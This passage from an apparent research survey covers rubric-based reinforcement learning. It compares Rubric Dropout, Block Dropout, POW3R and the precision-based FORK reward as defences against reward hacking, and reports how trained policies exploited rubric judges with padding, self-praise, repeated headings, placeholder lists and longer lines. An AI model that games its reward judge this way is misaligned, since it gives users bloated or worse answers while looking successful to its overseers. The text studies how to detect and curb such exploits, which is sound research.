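With half the criteria dropped, the gap between the judges shrank from 37.2 to 29.5 points for the largest policy in science, but only from 40.3 to 38.4 in medicine. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout helped by slowing the decline after the peak. In science, the largest policy lost 16.4 points after its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A gap remained when the researchers extended the runs to two full passes through the data.

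Nearly every figure comes from a single run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped, which the researchers ran twice. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, and the second is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. All the medical gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the larger science gains and the consistent direction of the results across model sizes make some real effect likely.

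In a sweep on the medical data, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria matched or beat the ordinary rubric, while dropping 60% did slightly worse. The researchers also compared dropout with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's verdicts vary most. POW3R averaged 27.0, below the ordinary rubric's 28.2, and the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the reference judge rejected rose from 40.4% to 42.2%. POW3R may have given extra weight to loopholes that only some answers exploit, and *DR Tulu*'s way of selecting criteria may have the same weakness. However, the comparison used only one run of a simplified POW3R.

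A variant called Block Dropout drops criteria with similar wording together. If two criteria reward the same behavior and each has a separate 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, and at least one still rewards the behavior the rest of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the reward half the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points above ordinary dropout, but the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs with ordinary dropout. Both block runs scored slightly below the stronger one.

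Late in the science runs with the fixed rubric, every answer from the policy without dropout reached the length limit, and most consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 between steps 300 and 600, compared with 0.347 with dropout. A developer can track answer length and entropy in the log without another judge, and a sudden fall in entropy after a patch would be a reason to read the answers.

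Dropout could weaken a patch if it sometimes drops the patch too. Suppose half the answers in a group contain self-praise and the answers are otherwise equal. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the self-praising answers get an advantage of −1 when the new negative criterion is present and +1 when it is absent, however large the penalty. If the criterion is missing on half the steps, these advantages average to zero. A developer who combines the methods should exempt the patch from dropout. The researchers mention this exemption as a possible extension but did not test it.

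### Charging for every sentence

A rubric that rewards coverage measures something like recall, the share of required content that the answer includes. *Eat Your Precision* adds precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Its method, FORK, splits the answer into sentences, and a judge marks which of them help meet each criterion. Each criterion has one credit, divided equally among those sentences. The judge then sets a threshold, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit meets that threshold. A separate check tests whether the sentence is factually correct.

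The reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as follows:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives recall more influence. Suppose the only criterion for the egg question is that the answer gives the time. The plain answer has one sentence, which gets full credit, so precision, recall and the reward are all 1. The padded answer from the first section gives the time in its first and third sentences and discusses eggs in general in its second. The first and third sentences get half a credit each. With a threshold of 0.4, both count as necessary, so precision is 2/3 and the reward at $\beta=1$ is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, neither does, and the reward is 0. Under coverage alone, both answers would score 1.

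The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, and GPT-5.4 evaluated the results. With FORK at $\beta=1$, answers averaged 3,533 characters, compared with 9,195 under coverage alone. Recall fell from 35.7% to 32.5%, and precision rose from 25.5% to 53.2%. Judges comparing answers without a rubric preferred the trained policy to its untrained version 68.0% of the time, up from 3.1%. Raising $\beta$ to 1.25 restored recall to 35.8% but lowered precision to 49.0%.

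Even so, GPT-5.4 considered nearly half the sentences unnecessary or wrong. The training judge's verdicts on necessity agreed only moderately with those of three frontier models (a correlation of 0.53 on 40 answers, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness), so a policy could still find unnecessary sentences that the judge accepts. A policy can also exploit the unit of measurement by putting more into each unit. In a simpler version of the method, answers averaged 4,312 characters when the units were sentences and 5,775 when they were lines. This is consistent with the policy learning to write longer lines, although the researchers don't test this explanation.

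FORK also counts a sentence as unnecessary if no criterion asks for it, so it could discourage a useful warning that the rubric's writer forgot. But safety ratings were 1.67 points higher on a 7-point scale with FORK than with coverage rewards, which suggests that removing padding mattered more than losing any such warnings.

### Adding instructions without changing the formula

*Eat Your Precision* includes the closest thing to a test of whether written patches prevent padding. The researchers trained other policies with the usual weighted sum and changed only the criteria or their weights. One version added two general criteria requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Another gave more weight to criteria that check for the absence of something. A third, OnlineRubrics, added criteria at each step after comparing the policy's answers with those of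 the untrained model.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Length (characters) | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| With two general criteria | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| With heavier absence criteria | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| With new criteria at each step | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| FORK ($\beta=1$) | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

None of the written changes came close to FORK. One likely reason is that the medical rubrics in this dataset have about 30 criteria on average, so one more of ordinary weight has little effect on the score. The pass-or-fail verdict probably matters too. Once an answer has failed "every part is needed", ten more useless sentences don't lower its score any further, whereas under FORK each one does. A patch against padding that deducts points for every repeated sentence might therefore do better than one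 that gives a single verdict, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The win rates depend on the evaluation prompt, which favours concise and accurate answers. In another version of FORK, the judge wrote new precision criteria for the policy's answers at every step. That policy won 14.3% of comparisons under the main prompt and 65.2% under a different one. The researchers didn't try the different prompt on the weighted-sum versions, so the last column may exaggerate their failure. The lengths don't depend on the evaluation prompt. The two general criteria also helped a little more on science questions, raising precision from 33.5% to 37.9%.

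Other results concern judges that had better instructions from the first step. Liu and colleagues had the reference judge write a rubric for each request and gave these rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning. The rubrics raised its agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 after it, yet policies trained under the fine-tuned judge still exploited it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the failure clauses most resemble a patch, and removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

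Reusing a repaired rubric worked poorly in one experiment by Fan and Yoon. They trained a new policy from the start on the final rubric of an earlier MetaRubric run, without revising it further. The new policy scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the policy whose rubric was revised during training and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the unrevised rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that a rubric adapted to a policy's late errors gives a different signal at the beginning of training. Each result comes from one run, so this is only a hint that a patch may suit one policy at one stage but not another.

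These experiments provide little direct evidence about patching a policy that has already learned an exploit. Rubric Dropout, ProRubric and FORK all started with an untrained policy and kept the same scoring method, so they show how to slow the growth of exploits, not how to remove one. OnlineRubrics and MetaRubric do change the criteria during training, but neither measures how often a particular exploit occurs before and after the change that targeted it. Liu and colleagues did aim new instructions at an established exploit, but the instructions failed.
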